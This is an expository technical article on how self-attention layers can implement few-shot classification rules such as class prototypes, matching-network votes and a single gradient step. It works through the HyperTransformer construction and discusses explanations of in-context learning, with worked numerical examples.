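# Whether self-attention can implement few-shot classification rules, and what this says about in-context learning

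## Few-shot classification, attention and in-context learning

Few-shot classification is the task of sorting new examples into classes given only a few labelled examples of each class. Researchers developed several simple rules for it in 2016 and 2017, mostly for images. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, also dates from 2017. Its central operation is self-attention, in which each position in a sequence gathers information from other positions. By 2020 it was clear that large transformers also have a few-shot ability. When the input contains a few labelled sentences, the model can label the next one without any change to its weights. This ability is called in-context learning.

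Attention compares vectors and averages them, and some of the older few-shot classification rules do little more than that. With suitable weights, an attention layer can carry out such a rule exactly. This doesn't show that language models do so, because a network that could run a rule may never learn it in training, and a trained network may give the same answers as the rule for some other reason.

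### The task

Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) tested the classifier in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* on $N$-way $K$-shot tasks. The classifier receives a small number $K$ of labelled examples from each of $N$ classes that never appeared in its training, and must assign new examples to those classes. Random guessing is right one time in $N$. The $NK$ labelled examples form the support set, and each example to be classified is a query example. One of their datasets, Omniglot, contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In a 5-way 1-shot task on Omniglot, the classifier receives one drawing of each of five unfamiliar characters and must identify which of the five a new drawing shows.

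A whole network retrained on five drawings would fit their incidental details as well as their shapes. The usual remedy is to do most of the learning beforehand. Vinyals and colleagues trained their network on "episodes", small practice tasks, each with its own classes and support set, so that training resembled the test.

What the network learns from the episodes is mainly an embedding, a function $f$ that turns an example $x$ into a vector $z = f(x)$. Write $z_i$ for the embedding of the $i$-th support example and $z$ for that of the query example. The label $y_i$ is "one-hot": a list of $N$ numbers with a 1 at the correct class and 0 everywhere else. A classifier gives each class a score $s_c$, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

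$$p_c = \frac{\exp(s_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(s_{c'})}$$

### Three classical rules

The simplest rule averages. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, represent each class by its prototype, the mean embedding of the class's support examples $S_c$, and score a class by how near its prototype lies to the query example:

$$m_c = \frac{1}{|S_c|} \sum_{i \in S_c} z_i, \qquad s_c = -\lVert z - m_c \rVert^2$$

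Multiplying out the square gives $-\lVert z\rVert^2 + 2\,m_c^\top z - \lVert m_c\rVert^2$. The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The other two terms form a linear classifier with weight vector $2m_c$ and bias $-\lVert m_c\rVert^2$, so the prototype rule computes a classifier's weights directly from class averages.

Matching networks, the method of Vinyals and colleagues, keep the support examples separate and let them vote. The prediction is a weighted sum of the support labels:

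$$\hat{y} = \sum_i a_i\, y_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(\cos(z, z_i))}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(z, z_j))}$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It lies between −1 and 1, so in this plain form the most similar example gets at most about 7.4 times the weight of the least similar one. Vinyals and colleagues already called the weights $a_i$ an attention mechanism, and described the limiting case as "pointing" to one support example and retrieving its label.

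The prototype rule and the weighted vote can give different answers. Suppose the embeddings are points on a line, with class A examples at 0 and 10, class B examples at 6 and 8, and the query at 9.5. The prototypes are 5 for A and 7 for B, so the prototype rule assigns the query to B. A vote whose weights fall off as $\exp(-\text{distance}^2)$ gives about 88% of its weight to the A example at 10, so it assigns the query to A. With only one example per class, each prototype is that example, and the two rules are identical under the same distance measure, as Snell and colleagues point out.

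On 5-way tasks from miniImageNet, a set of small photographs, Snell and colleagues report 68.2% accuracy for prototypes with five examples per class, against 51.1% for matching networks. With one example per class, the figures are 49.4% and 43.4%. Averaging cannot explain the one-shot gap, because the average of one example is the example itself. Snell and colleagues also used squared distance instead of cosine, and more classes per training episode, and those choices presumably account for part of the five-shot gap too.

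A third approach adjusts the classifier itself. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) start from weights $\theta$ and take one or a few gradient steps on the support set, each a small change in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{support}}(\theta)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. An outer training loop then learns the starting point $\theta$, just as the other two methods learn the embedding. It chooses $\theta$ to minimize the loss of the adapted weights $\theta'$ on new examples, summed over many tasks.

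For classification the loss is usually cross-entropy, minus the log of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Its gradient is short enough to derive for the case that matters most for attention, in which $f$ stays fixed and only a linear classifier on top of it changes. Let the classifier have one weight vector $w_c$ per class, with logits $s_c = w_c^\top z_i$ for support example $i$. If the correct class is $y$, then

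$$L_i = -\log p_y = -s_y + \log \sum_{c} \exp(s_c)$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $s_c$ is $p_c$, and the derivative of $-s_y$ is −1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Since $s_c$ changes with $w_c$ at the rate $z_i$,

$$\nabla_{w_c} L_i = (p_c - y_{i,c})\, z_i$$

The gradient for each class's weights is the predicted probability minus the one-hot label, times the embedding. With three classes and all weights at zero, each class starts at probability 1/3. One gradient step then adds $\tfrac{2}{3}\alpha z_i$ to the weights of the correct class and subtracts $\tfrac{1}{3}\alpha z_i$ from each of the others. Summed over the whole support set, these updates again depend on the class averages.

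### One attention head

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, as a system for translation. It represents its input as a sequence of vectors $h_1, h_2, \dots$, one per position. An attention head multiplies these by three learned matrices. The position that receives information supplies a query vector $q = W^Q h$ (which has nothing to do with the query example beyond the name), and every position that offers information supplies a key vector $k_i = W^K h_i$ and a value vector $v_i = W^V h_i$. The output is

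$$o = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q^\top k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the key vectors. The head scores each key against the query vector, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted average of the values. In many language models a mask sets the weights of later positions to zero, so that information flows only forward.

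Theorists often study a simpler version. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, show what happens when the softmax goes (the scaling by $\sqrt{d}$ goes too):

$$o = \sum_i (q^\top k_i)\, v_i = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big) q$$

The bracket is a matrix that depends only on the context, and the head applies it to the query vector as an ordinary layer applies its weights to an input. A linear attention head therefore builds a small set of temporary weights from the examples in its context, while the trained matrices $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$ stay fixed. *Transformers are RNNs* (2020) uses an intermediate form that replaces the inner product with a kernel, a similarity function $\phi(q)^\top \phi(k_i)$, but still divides by the sum of the weights. Irie and Gershman note that softmax lets a head discriminate sharply among many stored items, and that linear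 transformers perform well below softmax ones in practice. A result for linear attention therefore does not automatically apply to a language model.

To reproduce the few-shot rules with attention, let each support position hold its embedding and label, $h_i = [z_i, y_i]$, and let the query position hold $[z, 0]$. Let $W^Q$ and $W^K$ copy the embedding part and $W^V$ copy the label part. If the embeddings have length one and $W^Q$ also multiplies by $\sqrt{d}$, the softmax head at the query position computes exactly the vote of the matching network. (If the query position also attends to itself, all class scores shrink by the same factor, so their order does not change.) Without the softmax and the extra scaling, the same matrices give class $c$ the score $\sum_{i \in S_c} z^\top z_i = K\, m_c^\top z$, which is $K$ times the inner product of the query embedding and the class prototype. This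 is the prototype rule without the bias term, and it picks the same class as the full rule whenever all prototypes have the same length.

This construction assumes that each example is already paired with its label in the input. In a text prompt, a sentence spans many positions and its label has a separate position, so a real model would first have to combine each sentence with its label.

The rest of the transformer can help with that kind of work. Each layer runs several heads in parallel, eight in the original model, and each head can match on different features and copy different content. The attention is followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small two-layer network that transforms each position separately and can compute nonlinear functions that one head cannot. A residual connection around each of these two parts adds the part's output to its input instead of overwriting it.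 A stack of layers can therefore keep a running estimate and correct it gradually, which suits attempts to implement several gradient steps in a transformer. Vaswani and colleagues also rescale the vectors after every addition, a step called layer normalisation that many theoretical constructions leave out.

### In-context learning

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made the few-shot ability of large transformers widely known with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. In their few-shot setting the model receives a number of worked examples as text, typically 10 to 100, followed by one unfinished example, and continues the text. No gradient update takes place. A tiny prompt of this kind might read:

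> The soup arrived cold. Label: negative
>
> Lovely view and friendly staff. Label: positive
>
> I would not go back. Label:

This is a 2-way 1-shot task written as text, with the first two lines as the support set and the third as the query example. An important difference from Omniglot is that the characters in an Omniglot test are new to the network, whereas GPT-3's training data contained many positive and negative reviews. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns the task from the examples or recognises one it learned during training.

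Explanations of in-context learning divide roughly along that line. On one view, the model has learned a general algorithm, such as least squares or gradient descent, and runs it on the examples in the prompt. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) took this view in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, where they described GPT models as implicitly performing gradient descent.

Xie and Liang (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, took the other side. Each document in the training data has a hidden theme or "concept", and a good next-word predictor must infer it. Given a prompt, the same habit yields

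$$p(\text{label} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{concept}} p(\text{label} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})$$

and the examples do their work through the last factor, by showing which known task is in play. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) accordingly files the account under skill recognition. Xie and Liang also trained LSTMs, an older type of network, on their artificial data, and these learned in context as well. So at least some in-context learning does not need a transformer.

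Copying is a more mechanical explanation of in-context learning. Some attention heads match the current position with an earlier, similar one and copy the token that followed it. On a labelling prompt, a softer version of this would match the new sentence with similar earlier sentences and copy their labels, which is nearly the same as the matching network's vote. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory on language models, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) cite causal evidence that repeated patterns in a prompt activate such copying circuits.

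These accounts can be compatible, because the Bayesian one describes which predictions the network makes, while an algorithm or a copying head describes how it makes them. The mechanism can also vary with the training data. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained transformers on sequences from a finite set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. They found two qualitatively different mechanisms, and the number of chains in the training set helped determine whether a network memorised the chains or generalised.

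Gan and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Min and colleagues in which random labels in the prompt only slightly lowered the accuracy of 12 models, including GPT-3. This is hard to explain with any of the three classical rules, because a vote, a prototype or a gradient step given random labels should do no better than chance. But in a 2023 study by Wei and colleagues, which the survey also covers, larger models followed flipped labels that contradicted their prior knowledge, while smaller ones often ignored them. The use of labels seems to depend on the model and the task, so neither result should be generalized to all language models.

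### Can implement, learns, relies on

Theorists of deep learning have long distinguished what a network can represent from what training reaches, and Zhao (2026) organises much of the field around this distinction in *From Approximation to Emergence*. For few-shot rules, the further claim that a pretrained model actually depends on the rule needs its own evidence. If it does, then the network can implement the rule and training found it, but the converse does not hold.

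An explicit construction proves that attention can implement a rule, and anyone can check the matrices given above by multiplying them out. How much the result depends on its assumptions is still an open question. These assumptions cover the input format, the type of attention (linear or softmax), the number of heads and layers, and whether the match is exact or approximate.

Whether training finds the rule depends on the data, the architecture and the optimiser. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, observe that most theories either assume an ideal predictor or set the weights by hand, with no guarantee that ordinary training would find them. The exceptions make strong simplifying assumptions. For example, *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that a one-layer transformer can learn to predict from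 the single nearest neighbour, which is a weighted vote with all the weight on one example.

Where no theorem is available, researchers train networks from scratch and compare their outputs with the rule's. If the test inputs resemble the training inputs, a match is weak evidence that the network implements the rule. Maleki and colleagues describe experiments in which transformers trained on linear regression matched the error of least squares, even on tasks absent from training. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites other experiments in which such transformers failed when the distribution of prompts shifted. A network that computed least squares would not be expected to fail this way.

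Reliance is the hardest to show, because a large pretrained model may contain several mechanisms that produce the same label, so accuracy alone is weak evidence of which one it uses. On one-shot prompts, the prototype rule and the vote give the same label if they share a distance, so one-shot results can't distinguish them, but prompts built like the number-line example could. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors, can show that class averages are present inside the model but not whether the model uses them. Testing that requires a causal intervention, such as disabling the heads that supposedly carry the vote, or swapping the label information those heads read, and checking whether the answer changes as the rule predicts. Even a successful intervention leaves room for other mechanisms, and Maleki and colleagues note that the field has no agreed way to judge whether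 such an explanation is complete.

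## An attention layer that writes a classifier: the HyperTransformer

The attention head described above compares the query example with each support example in the same sequence. Attention can also turn the support set into the weights of a classifier before any query example arrives. Zhmoginov, Sandler and Vladymyrov (2022) built a few-shot system at Google that does this, described in *HyperTransformer*. A transformer reads the labelled support images and outputs the weights of a small convolutional neural network (CNN), a common type of image classifier. The CNN then classifies the query images by itself. A network that generates another network's weights is called a hypernetwork, hence the name.

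The HyperTransformer can generate all the layers of the CNN or only the last one, the logits layer, which holds one weight vector per class. To motivate the design, Zhmoginov and colleagues argue that a single self-attention layer with suitable weights can generate the logits layer by averaging the embeddings of each class. They add that the result corresponds to one gradient step on the cross-entropy loss. The averaging is easy to confirm. The link with gradient descent is also correct, but it generally requires every class to have the same number of support examples.

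### One gradient step from a neutral start

Suppose the logits layer has a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$ for each of the $N$ classes, so that $s_c = w_c^\top z + b_c$. Few-shot training numbers the classes arbitrarily, so the class that is number 1 in one episode may be number 4 in the next. Favouring number 1 at the start would not help, so Zhmoginov and colleagues choose a starting point with the same $w_c$ and the same $b_c$ for every class. They assume this starting point and do not prove that training produces it.

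With identical weights, every class starts at probability $1/N$ whatever the image. Putting $p_c = 1/N$ into the cross-entropy gradient derived earlier, averaging over the $n$ support examples and moving against the gradient with step size $\alpha$ gives

$$\Delta w_c = \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_{i,c}-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\,z_i, \qquad \Delta b_c = \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_{i,c}-\frac{1}{N}\Big)$$

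This extends the earlier three-class example to $N$ classes and a whole support set. Collecting the $1/N$ terms separates the update into two parts:

$$\Delta w_c = \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i\in S_c} z_i \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{N}\,g, \qquad g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i$$

The vector $g$ is the mean of the whole support set. It is the same for every class, so it lowers or raises all the logits by the same amount, and the softmax cancels it. The $1/N$ term in the bias and the shared starting weights cancel for the same reason. What remains is

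$$s_c = \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{i\in S_c}\big(z_i^\top z + 1\big) + \text{a term equal for all classes}$$

After one step, the classifier's score for a class is the sum of the query example's inner products with that class's support examples, plus the number of those examples. The step size affects the classifier's confidence but not which class it predicts.

Finn and colleagues update the whole network, including the part that computes the embeddings. From a neutral start, though, where the class weight vectors $w_c$ are all equal, their first step changes only the logits layer. The gradient of the loss with respect to an embedding is $\sum_c (p_c - y_{i,c})\,w_c$. When the $w_c$ are equal, this is their shared value times $\sum_c (p_c - y_{i,c})$, which is zero because the probabilities and the one-hot label each sum to one. Zhmoginov and colleagues reach a slightly weaker conclusion by expanding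 the network's output to first order. At that order, any change to the embedding shifts the outputs for all classes equally, so only changes to the logits layer can separate the classes. After the first step the weight vectors differ, and the argument no longer applies.

### How attention writes the weights

The construction uses two kinds of token, the vectors that enter the transformer. A support token $[\xi(y_i),\, z_i]$ joins a code for an example's label to the example's embedding. The codes are learned, but they only identify a class within the episode, such as "class 3 of this episode". Each class $c$ also has one placeholder token $[\mu(c),\, 0]$, which contains a code for the class and zeros in place of the embedding. The attention layer's output at that token's position becomes the weight vector $w_c$.

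The appendix of *HyperTransformer* lists what the attention matrices must do but doesn't write them out. Concrete matrices are simple to choose if the label codes and placeholder codes are all unit vectors at right angles to one another.

- The matrix for query vectors turns the placeholder code $\mu(c)$ into $\beta\,\xi(c)$, where $\beta$ is a large number that also absorbs the usual scaling by $\sqrt{d}$.
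- The matrix for keys copies the label code of each support token and ignores the rest. Placeholders have no label code, so their keys are zero.
- The matrix for values copies the embedding and drops the label.

The score between placeholder $c$ and a support example is then $\beta$ if the example belongs to class $c$ and 0 otherwise. Placeholders score 0 with one another and contribute nothing, because their values are zero, but they still take up a little of the attention. With $n_c$ examples in class $c$, the output is

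$$o_c = \frac{e^{\beta}\sum_{i\in S_c} z_i + \sum_{i\notin S_c} z_i}{n_c\,e^{\beta} + (n-n_c) + N}$$

As $\beta$ grows, this approaches the prototype $m_c$. The match is approximate for any finite $\beta$, but a moderate value already gets close. In an example with two classes, A contains $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, and B contains $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$. The prototype of A is $(0.9, 0.3)$, and with $\beta = 5$ the head returns about $(0.886, 0.302)$.

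Codes at right angles to each other need $2N$ dimensions, one for each label and one for each placeholder. Zhmoginov and colleagues typically used 32 dimensions, which is more than the 10 needed for 5-way tasks but fewer than the 40 needed for 20-way Omniglot. They note that larger codes would let the model separate labels and weight slices completely but would slow training.

To reproduce the full gradient update, a second head gives every token the same weight and so returns a multiple of $g$. The matrix that combines the heads then subtracts it. With equal class sizes, $n_c/n = 1/N$ and the update becomes

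$$\Delta w_c = \frac{\alpha}{N}\,(m_c - g)$$

which is a class mean from one head minus the overall mean from the other. Since $g$ cancels in the softmax, the second head makes no difference to the predictions, and a single head is enough to imitate the classifier after one step. In their main text, Zhmoginov and colleagues drop the $g$ term by assuming that the embeddings average to zero. For the purpose of prediction they didn't need to.

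The HyperTransformer generates the CNN's weights without using the query example, which the CNN then classifies with those weights. Other constructions include the query example in the sequence and store the update in its token.

### Forerunners without a transformer

Writing class averages directly into a classifier is an older idea. Qi, Brown and Lowe (2017), in *Low-Shot Learning with Imprinted Weights*, started with an image classifier trained on many base classes and added one weight vector for each new class. To get this vector, they scaled each embedding to length one, averaged over the new class's examples, and rescaled the average to length one. They call this imprinting, and it requires no gradient steps. On photographs of 200 bird species, half of them new to the classifier, they found that comparing an image with the class average generalised better than comparing it with each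 stored example.

Imprinting needs a scale factor before it can share a softmax with trained weights. With unit vectors, the logits are cosine similarities, which lie between -1 and 1, so with 100 classes even a perfect match gives the correct class a probability of at most about 7%. Qi and colleagues therefore multiply all the logits by a learned factor, which, like the step size above, changes the confidence but not the ranking of the classes.

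Gidaris and Komodakis (2018), in *Dynamic Few-Shot Visual Learning without Forgetting*, independently used the same kind of feature averaging and ran into a related problem. Training shapes the weight vectors of the base classes over many small gradient steps, while those of the new classes are computed from a few embeddings. The two sets of vectors can have completely different lengths, and an inner product favours the longer ones. Replacing the inner product with cosine similarity removes the problem. It also improved the embeddings, and accuracy on new classes in five-shot miniImageNet tasks rose from 64.6% to 72.8%.

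Gidaris and Komodakis also used attention, but over the base classes instead of the support set. The embedding of a new animal serves as the query, and the head returns a mixture of the weight vectors of similar animals from the base classes. The final weight vector combines this mixture with the average of the support examples. Adding the mixture raised one-shot accuracy from 55.3% to 58.6%, but five-shot accuracy only from 74.7% to 74.9%. The larger one-shot gain makes sense because a single example gives a poor estimate of a class, so prior knowledge helps more.

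In these systems the averaging was part of the design. The HyperTransformer instead uses a general transformer, which training could shape into an averaging rule or something else. *HyperTransformer* mentions imprinting as a closely related idea, and its gradient derivation gives one reason why imprinting works. Up to scaling, the imprinted vector is what a neutral classifier would learn from its first gradient step on a balanced support set. *Meta-Dataset* (2019) combines averaging and gradient descent in a method called Proto-MAML, which sets the last layer to the prototype classifier and then takes gradient steps. Proto-MAML did much better on that benchmark than ordinary gradient-based adaptation.

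### Sums and means

The four points used above make the comparison concrete. Class A has $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, class B has $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$, and the query example is $(0.6, 0.8)$. All five vectors have length one. The embeddings of A add up to $(1.8, 0.6)$ and those of B to $(-0.6, 1.8)$. With two classes, each embedding enters the update with weight $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$, so with step size 1 the weight change for A is

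$$\Delta w_A = \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12\,\big[(1.8,\,0.6) - (-0.6,\,1.8)\big] = (0.3,\,-0.15)$$

and the change for B is $(-0.3,\,0.15)$. The biases stay at zero because the classes are the same size. The query example gets a logit of 0.06 for A and −0.06 for B, so the classifier picks A with a probability of about 53%. The prototypes, $(0.9, 0.3)$ and $(-0.3, 0.9)$, have inner products of 0.78 and 0.54 with the query example, so the prototype rule also picks A.

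If class B gets a second copy of $(0, 1)$, the weight change for A becomes $(0.24, -0.22)$. The logits are then −0.032 for A and 0.032 for B, so the gradient step now picks B. The bias update widens the gap by adding 0.1 to B and subtracting 0.1 from A. The prototype of B moves only a little, to about $(-0.2, 0.93)$, and the prototype rule still picks A.

| | A, four points | B, four points | A, with the copy | B, with the copy |
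|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of inner products (gradient step, without bias) | 1.56 | 1.08 | 1.56 | 1.88 |
| Mean inner product (prototype rule) | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The gradient step sums the examples of each class, so a larger class gets a larger total. The prototype rule divides that total by the number of examples to get a mean. Softmax weights must sum to one, so the head constructed above also returns means. It chooses the same class as a gradient step when all classes in the support set have the same number of examples, but the two can choose differently when class sizes are unequal, as they do here. Linear attention does not normalise its weights, so it would return sums.

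Whether sums or means are better depends on why the classes are imbalanced. If B is more common in the support set because it is more common in the world, the extra weight is useful prior information. In this example, the extra point is a duplicate, so it adds no information about where class B lies, but it still contributes to the gradient step.

A softmax head can approximate class sums by putting most of its attention on tokens whose values are zero. The denominator then hardly depends on the class size, so the output is nearly proportional to the class sum. The placeholders could serve as these tokens. With the duplicate in place, the head's choice flips from A to B once the placeholders together receive about 2.9 times as much attention as one matching example. But the matrices described by Zhmoginov and colleagues make attention to the placeholders negligible, so they produce means.

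The experiments cannot show which version the trained model uses, because every task has the same number of labelled examples per class, so sums and means rank the classes identically.

### When prototype rules disagree with one another

Even after settling on means, one has to choose how to compare a prototype with the query example. Without the terms that are equal for all classes, the three usual scores are

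$$\text{inner product: } m_c^\top z, \qquad \text{cosine: } \frac{m_c^\top z}{\lVert m_c\rVert}, \qquad \text{squared Euclidean distance: } m_c^\top z - \tfrac12\lVert m_c\rVert^2$$

The scores differ only in how they treat the length of the prototype, so they rank the classes identically if all prototypes are equally long. In the four-point example, both prototypes have a squared length of 0.9, so the choice of score doesn't matter.

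Scaling every embedding to length one is not enough to guarantee this. The mean of several unit vectors is shorter than one unless they all coincide, so a scattered class has a short prototype. Suppose the query example is $(1, 0)$ and class B consists of $(1, 0)$ and $(0, -1)$, so its prototype is $(0.5, -0.5)$, with length 0.71. Suppose also that the examples of class A all coincide, so its prototype has length one. Class A then wins if the cosine between its prototype and the query example is above 0.5 under the inner product, 0.71 under cosine similarity, or 0.75 under Euclidean distance. The inner product favours the compact class because its prototype is longer, while the Euclidean score penalises length and so makes it harder for that class to win.

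The gradient step from a neutral start corresponds to the inner-product version. Snell and colleagues prefer the Euclidean version and pair it with averages because the mean minimizes the total squared Euclidean distance to the examples, but not the total cosine distance. Qi and colleagues avoid choosing between the versions by rescaling the averages to length one, which makes all three scores agree.

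Using a single prototype per class also assumes that each class forms one cluster. Westerhoff, Atefi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Robust Weight Imprinting* with four pretrained image networks on twelve classification tasks, using all the available training data instead of a few examples. Average accuracy was 86.8% with one normalised mean per class, 91.1% with twenty cluster centres per class, and 94.5% with a least-squares classifier, which also takes account of how the classes relate to one another. Rules that treat each class separately, as averaging does, therefore lose some accuracy when data are plentiful, but with one to five examples per class there is much less structure to recover.

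### Unlabelled examples and a second layer

Zhmoginov and colleagues extend the construction to handle support sets in which some examples have no label. These examples enter the transformer with a special code meaning "unlabelled" in place of a label code. A single layer of the kind described above cannot use them because their keys match no placeholder, but two layers can use them as follows.

In the first layer, the query and key vectors are proportional to the embeddings, so an unlabelled example attends most to the examples that resemble it. The values carry the label codes, and the residual connection adds their attention-weighted average to the unlabelled token, which in effect gives the example a label. In the second layer, as before, each placeholder attends to the tokens that contain its label code and averages their embeddings. These tokens now include the unlabelled examples that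 have received the code. The code may be weak in those tokens, since an unlabelled example also attends to itself and to other unlabelled examples. But if the label codes are at right angles, even a weak code can direct the second layer's attention, provided that layer's attention scores are sharp enough.

The four points show how this can help. Suppose only $(1, 0)$ is labeled A and only $(0, 1)$ is labeled B. The query $(0.6, 0.8)$ has inner products of 0.6 and 0.8 with them, so the one-shot rule gives B. Suppose $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$ are then added without labels. The point $(0.8, 0.6)$ is more similar to the A example (0.8 against 0.6), and $(-0.6, 0.8)$ is much more similar to the B example (0.8 against −0.6). If both layers match sharply, the class means are the same as in the original example, and the answer changes to A.

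A classical version of this rule already existed. In *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification*, Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues (2018) compute ordinary prototypes, assign each unlabelled example partly to each class according to its distance from the prototypes, and recompute the prototypes with these partial members included. They found that repeating the refinement brought no further gain. The attention version compares an unlabelled example with individual labelled examples instead of class means, though these are the same when each class has only one labelled example. Its second layer also passes the partial labels through an exponential, so an ambiguous example counts for much less than a confidently classified one, whereas Ren and colleagues weight each example in direct proportion to its membership.

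Zhmoginov and colleagues tested the idea on tieredImageNet, a large set of photographs that Ren and colleagues introduced. Each task has five classes, with one labelled example per class.

| Unlabelled examples per class | Transformer layers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 56.0% |
| 4 | 1 | 56.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 59.9% |
| 4 | 3 | 59.9% |

With one layer, the unlabelled examples barely help. With two layers, accuracy rises by more than three points, and a third layer adds nothing. The two-layer rule predicts this pattern. More unlabelled examples raise accuracy further, to 61.5% with nine per class and three layers, but five labelled examples per class give a much higher accuracy of 69.9%.

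But extra depth might have helped for other reasons. On Omniglot, a second transformer layer also improved accuracy when every support example had a label. Comparing one and two layers on the same tieredImageNet tasks, without unlabelled examples, would show how much of the three-point gain comes from depth alone. The plateau after two layers is somewhat better evidence for the rule, since a general benefit of depth need not stop there.

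With more unlabelled examples in the support set, the model tended to get stuck during training, generating CNNs with essentially random outputs. Hiding most of the unlabelled examples at first and adding them gradually over the first half of training solved the problem.

### What accuracy can tell

With only the logits layer generated, on top of a learned four-layer CNN with 64 channels per layer, the HyperTransformer compares with prototypical networks as follows on 5-way tasks:

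| | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot | tieredImageNet, 1-shot | tieredImageNet, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperTransformer | 54.1% | 68.5% | 56.3% | 73.9% |
| Prototypical networks | 49.4% | 68.2% | 53.3% | 72.7% |

The HyperTransformer outperforms prototypical networks in every comparison, but the gap is widest in the one-shot tasks, where each class has only one example and there is nothing to average. The likely causes are how the embedding was trained and the additional capacity of the transformer, which also receives features of each image from a second extractor. This is not a controlled comparison of the two rules, because the miniImageNet figures for prototypical networks come from the original 2017 experiments, which differed in other ways too.

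A smaller experiment is more informative about the construction because it used almost exactly the architecture that the construction requires. Zhmoginov and colleagues took image embeddings from a large pretrained network and generated a classifier on top of them with one attention layer, two heads and no MLP. It scored 66.2% on one-shot and 81.6% on five-shot tieredImageNet tasks. LEO, a method that generates weights from the same embeddings and then refines them with several gradient steps, had scored 66.3% and 81.4%. A layer of this shape is evidently enough for competitive results, and training can find good weights for it. The accuracy doesn't show whether those weights compute class averages.

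The HyperTransformer can also adapt the embedding to each task, which the averaging rule cannot do. On 20-way Omniglot tasks with five examples per class, a CNN with four channels reached 77.9% accuracy when the transformer generated only its final (logits) layer and 82.0% when it generated convolutional layers too. Adapting the embedding evidently helps when the CNN is too small for one embedding to serve all tasks. With eight channels, the gain was only 0.2 points, from 94.4% to 94.6%. Generating only the final layer was therefore enough for all but the smallest CNNs, and the construction covers this case.

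These scores are now far below the best. *Depth-guided Geometric Adaptation for Few-shot Image Classification* (2026) lists 68.3% on one-shot tieredImageNet tasks for prototypical networks with a larger CNN, and 80.1% for a vision transformer with 22 million weights. *EfficientFSL* (2026) reports 93.3% with class prototypes on a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. This figure is not strictly comparable, because tieredImageNet is part of ImageNet and the pretraining data very probably included the test classes. Still, the accuracy of a prototype rule has risen from 53% to over 90% as the embeddings improved, which is far more than the differences between classification rules.

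Later work still generates weights but does not necessarily rely on attention to do the averaging. *Continual HyperTransformer* (Vladymyrov, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2023) feeds the generated weights back into the transformer so that the CNN can learn a series of tasks. It replaces the generated logits layer, which would have to grow with each new class, with class prototypes computed explicitly from the CNN's embeddings. In *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026), a transformer compresses the support set into one vector, from which a decoder generates every weight of a small task-specific transformer.

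### Reading the attention maps

Zhmoginov and colleagues examined the attention maps of some trained models, which show how much weight each position gives to every other. If a model followed the construction, the placeholder for class $c$ would attend to the examples of class $c$. In a model with one head and one layer, trained on five-shot miniImageNet tasks, they found that each placeholder instead attended to the examples of every class except its own.

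Their suggested explanation is that the model averages the embeddings of the other classes and then inverts the result. The algebra supports this as a possibility. With $N$ classes of equal size, the average over all classes except $c$ is

$$\frac{N g - m_c}{N-1}$$

and its negative is $\frac{1}{N-1}\,m_c$ minus a multiple of $g$. Since $g$ is the same for every class, it cancels in the softmax, and the logits differ from those of the inner-product prototype rule only by a factor of $1/(N-1)$. In the four-point example, the weight vector for A becomes the negative of B's prototype, $(0.3, -0.9)$, and the one for B becomes $(-0.9, -0.3)$. Their logits for the query example are −0.54 and −0.78, so A wins by 0.24, exactly as it does with ordinary prototypes. The inverted scheme even comes closer to the full gradient update with a single head, because it subtracts the other classes' examples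 instead of ignoring them. The equivalence does depend on class size. With three or more classes of unequal size, the average over the others leans towards the larger ones, and the ranking can change.

The map alone doesn't establish that the model does this. It shows where the attention goes, but not what information the head takes from there or what later layers do with it. With the same map, the head would write a good classifier if its value matrix flips the sign of the embeddings, but one that favours the wrong classes if the matrix copies them unchanged and nothing later reverses the sign. The values might also carry only some features of the embedding, or features that have little to do with the class average. The trained model's accuracy rules out the unhelpful options, but many useful ones remain. Zhmoginov and colleagues say that a more careful analysis would be necessary before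 drawing final conclusions.

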